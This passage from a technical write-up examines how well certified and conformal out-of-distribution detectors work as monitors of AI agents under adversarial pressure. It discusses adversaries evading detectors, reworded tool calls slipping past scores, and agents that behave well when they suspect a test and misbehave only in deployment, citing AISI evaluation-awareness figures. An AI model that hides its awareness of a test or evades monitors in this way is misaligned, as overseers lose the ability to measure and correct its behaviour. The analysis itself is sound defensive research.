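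On one ImageNet network, the energy detector had an AUROC of 0.1% for one kind of alteration, far worse than guessing, because it nearly always rated the altered images as more familiar than unaltered ones. A detector that also flagged unusually low energies would have caught them, but an adversary who knew this could aim for an average energy instead. The two detectors based on Mahalanobis distance did best. One reached an AUROC of 99.95% on the same alteration but only 53% on another kind. Nobody had designed these attacks to evade the detectors, so an adversary who was trying to evade them would probably succeed more often.

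A detector that resists every attack tried so far may still fail against a stronger one. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retested two published defenses with better attacks and found both much weaker than their developers had reported. After retraining, one of them separated CIFAR-10 images from photos of house numbers with an AUROC of 99.3%, but this fell to 4.6% under attack.

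### Certified detection

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated distance can get a particular input accepted, whatever method the adversary uses. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, obtained such proofs by passing intervals through the network in place of single numbers. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and each pixel may change by up to 0.01, so every pixel starts as a small interval. Suppose a unit in the network computes 2u − v, where u lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and v between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between

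2·0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2·0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1

Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper limit on the classifier's confidence that holds for every allowed change. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 is given a picture of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of its ten classes. The proof shows that the network's confidence in every class stays below 22.7% under any allowed change, compared with 10% per class for complete uncertainty.

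The intervals are wider than necessary because u and v may not be able to reach their extremes at the same time, and the excess width grows with every layer. The method therefore needs a fairly shallow network, which classifies less accurately. When Meinke and colleagues retrained it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 87%, compared with 95% for a standard network.

Their own method avoids this loss by keeping the standard classifier and adding a small certified network beside it. The small network estimates the probability r that an image is familiar. If the classifier's confidence is c and there are K classes, the combined confidence is

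r·c + (1 − r)/K

An adversary may push the classifier's confidence, c, to 1, but the certificate limits r, the estimated probability that the input comes from the training distribution. With ten classes and a proven maximum of 0.2 for r, the combined confidence can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 28%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays at 95%. Meinke and colleagues also proved, under a mild condition that held wherever they checked it, that with K classes the combined confidence falls to 1/K as an input moves far from the training data, whereas ordinary softmax confidence rises.

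The guaranteed performance under attack is much worse than the performance on unaltered images. For a network that recognizes nine types of animal, the AUROC for pictures of aircraft was 99.8% without an attack, and the proven minimum under attack was 67.4%. For flowers, the figures were 96.9% and 57.5%. The attacks came within 1.4 points of the proven minimum in every test, so better proofs could raise the guarantees for these networks by at most 1.4 points.

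*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of proof that works with any network. The idea, called randomized smoothing, is to add random noise to the input many times and average the network's outputs. An average over noise can't change abruptly when the input moves a little. If the averaged confidence p is above 50% and the noise has standard deviation σ, then within a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) the confidence is at most

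p + √(2/π)·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With p = 60% and σ = 0.12, the limit is 80% and holds within a distance of 0.03, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Above p = 66% or so, the formula gives more than 100% and is no use. The certificate covers the averaged network and not the original. Computing it takes 10,000 noisy copies of each image, and it has a small chance of being wrong. The "denoised" part of the name refers to a second model that removes noise before classification, which makes the predictions more accurate.

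Franco and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. The last column shows what the interval method can prove for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel:

| Method | Accuracy on familiar images | Missed, unaltered | Missed under the attacks tried | Proven limit on misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on outliers only | 95.5% | 4.7% | 70.3% | 100% |
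| Bitterwolf and colleagues | 90.1% | 30.0% | 47.6% | 72.5% |
| Meinke and colleagues | 95.5% | 5.5% | 86.5% | 100% |
| Franco and colleagues | 95.5% | 5.3% | 34.6% | 100% |

A proven upper limit of 100% on the miss rate guarantees nothing. The only method with a limit below 100% misses 30% of unaltered images, and its limit allows it to miss almost three quarters of altered ones. Meinke and colleagues themselves wrote that no current method could prove a useful limit on the miss rate under attack.

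Franco and colleagues also give a figure of 67.9% for their own method, based on the smoothing proof, but this is not a limit on misses. Images whose averaged confidence is 50% or lower get a score of zero, as if they were certainly unfamiliar, although the theorem doesn't cover them. The certified distance also varies from image to image and can be almost zero.

These certificates have a more basic limit for detecting new kinds of harm, because they assume the adversary can slightly alter an unfamiliar image but cannot choose which image to start from. Meinke and colleagues point out that if the adversary could choose freely, a single unfamiliar image with high confidence would bring the AUROC close to zero. An adversary with an AI agent can usually make that choice.

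### Conformal thresholds under attack

Robust conformal prediction extends a conformal guarantee to inputs that somebody has altered. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) requires the guarantee to hold for every alteration within a distance ε of the original. Such alterations break exchangeability. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reports experiments in which changes too small to notice drastically reduced coverage. The remedy is to use a conservative score, a proven bound on the score the unaltered input could have had.

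If the operator calibrates on ordinary runs, the robust version protects those runs from tampering that would make them look unusual. It raises an alarm only if every run within distance ε of the observed one scores above the threshold. This keeps the false-alarm rate at 1% under such tampering, but it also makes misbehavior easier to miss.

An operator who wants to limit misses has to calibrate on harmful runs instead, and reverse the rule:

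1. The operator sets the threshold t so that the detector misses at most 5% of unaltered harmful runs from some source.
2. The adversary takes a run x from that source and changes it into x′, at most a distance ε away.
3. The operator computes the highest score that any run within ε of x′ could have. Since x is one of those runs, the result is at least S(x).
4. The detector flags x′ if the result is above t. The adversary gets through only if S(x) was already at or below t, which has a probability of at most 5%.

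Protecting against these alterations causes more false alarms. Suppose ordinary scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, harmful scores follow one with mean 5 and the same standard deviation, and an alteration can move any score by up to 2. Without protection, the threshold is about 3.4 and the false-alarm rate is 0.04%. With protection, the operator has to add 2 to every score, including those of ordinary runs, which raises the false-alarm rate to 8.8%.

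The guarantee also assumes that the adversary starts from the kind of harm in the calibration data. It covers disguised versions of that harm but may not cover a new kind, which could be far more than ε away from anything the operator has seen.

Other work has reduced the computation that robust conformal methods need or made them less conservative. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs one noisy copy of each input, where Franco and colleagues used 10,000. But its guarantee holds on average over the noise, not for each input, and it fails if the noise is fixed in advance and the adversary can plan around it. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) alters the calibration data as well as the test data. Coverage under attack changed steadily with the strength of the alteration in calibration,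 so an operator can pick a strength that keeps coverage near its target for a range of attacks. This is useful when the operator can estimate how strong the attacks will be.

### What is a small change to a run?

All these proofs need a way to measure the distance between inputs. For photographs, the difference in pixel values works fairly well, since changing every pixel by 0.01 almost never changes what the picture shows. Sequences of tool calls have no such measure. Changing one letter of an email address can send a private file to a stranger, while renaming the variables throughout a script changes hundreds of tokens but not what the script does.

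Even if we measure changes to a command simply by counting changed tokens, the number of possible versions grows too fast to check them all. A command of 100 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, has about 10 million versions that differ in one token and about 5 × 10¹³ that differ in two. Interval methods avoid checking every version of an image individually because pixel values vary continuously, but tokens are discrete, with no values between them.

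Chen and colleagues define an allowed change as any change that preserves the meaning of the input, which fits agents better. For an agent, that would include every run with the same harmful result, however the agent words its reasoning, orders its steps or divides the work among tools. This set is the H of the worst-case condition, or at least a large part of it. Nobody knows how to compute the lowest value of a language-model-based score over such a set.

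Robustness is easier to achieve if the score ignores whatever the adversary can vary freely. For example, a monitor might score only the recipients of an agent's emails and flag every address that is not on an approved list. Rewording an email can't change its score, so no special proof of robustness to rewording is needed. But the operator has to know in advance that recipients matter. Such a rule covers only one route to harm, and it works more like a permission check than a detector of new behavior. Tool-call scores that compare words are more vulnerable, as shown by the tests with values that never appeared literally in the outside text.

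### When the agent suspects a test

An agent can also defeat a guarantee without knowing anything about the detector. If it behaves better when it recognizes that it is being tested, its test runs do not represent its runs in deployment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in one of its pre-deployment tests, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

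In Anthropic's own audits of the model, 43% of transcripts were scored as showing that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. But the blogger cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company's report gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the behavior better or worse.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested breaks exchangeability between test runs and real runs when it changes the agent's behavior and is more common in one set than the other. If the agent suspects a test in 96% of both, the two sets can still look alike. Let a be the share of test runs in which the agent suspects a test, and b the share of real runs. If nothing else differs, the total variation distance between test runs and real runs is at most |a − b|. A 1% conformal threshold calibrated on test runs then has a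 false-alarm rate of at most 1% + |a − b| in deployment. With a = 96% and b = 20%, that limit is 77%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, the operator can still calibrate the false alarm rate on ordinary runs from deployment. Estimating how often the agent misbehaves is harder. Suppose it behaves well in 1,000 test runs. By the rule of three, its rate of misbehavior is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if it suspected a test in 96% of those runs, and always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper limit on its rate of misbehavior in such runs is then about 7%.

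Discarding runs in which the agent mentions a test would not solve this. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

Detection rates have the same weakness, because operators have to measure them mostly on harmful runs from tests. An agent that misbehaves only when it believes the work is real would produce no harmful runs in those tests. It would produce them only in deployment, where the operator can learn from them only if somebody notices.
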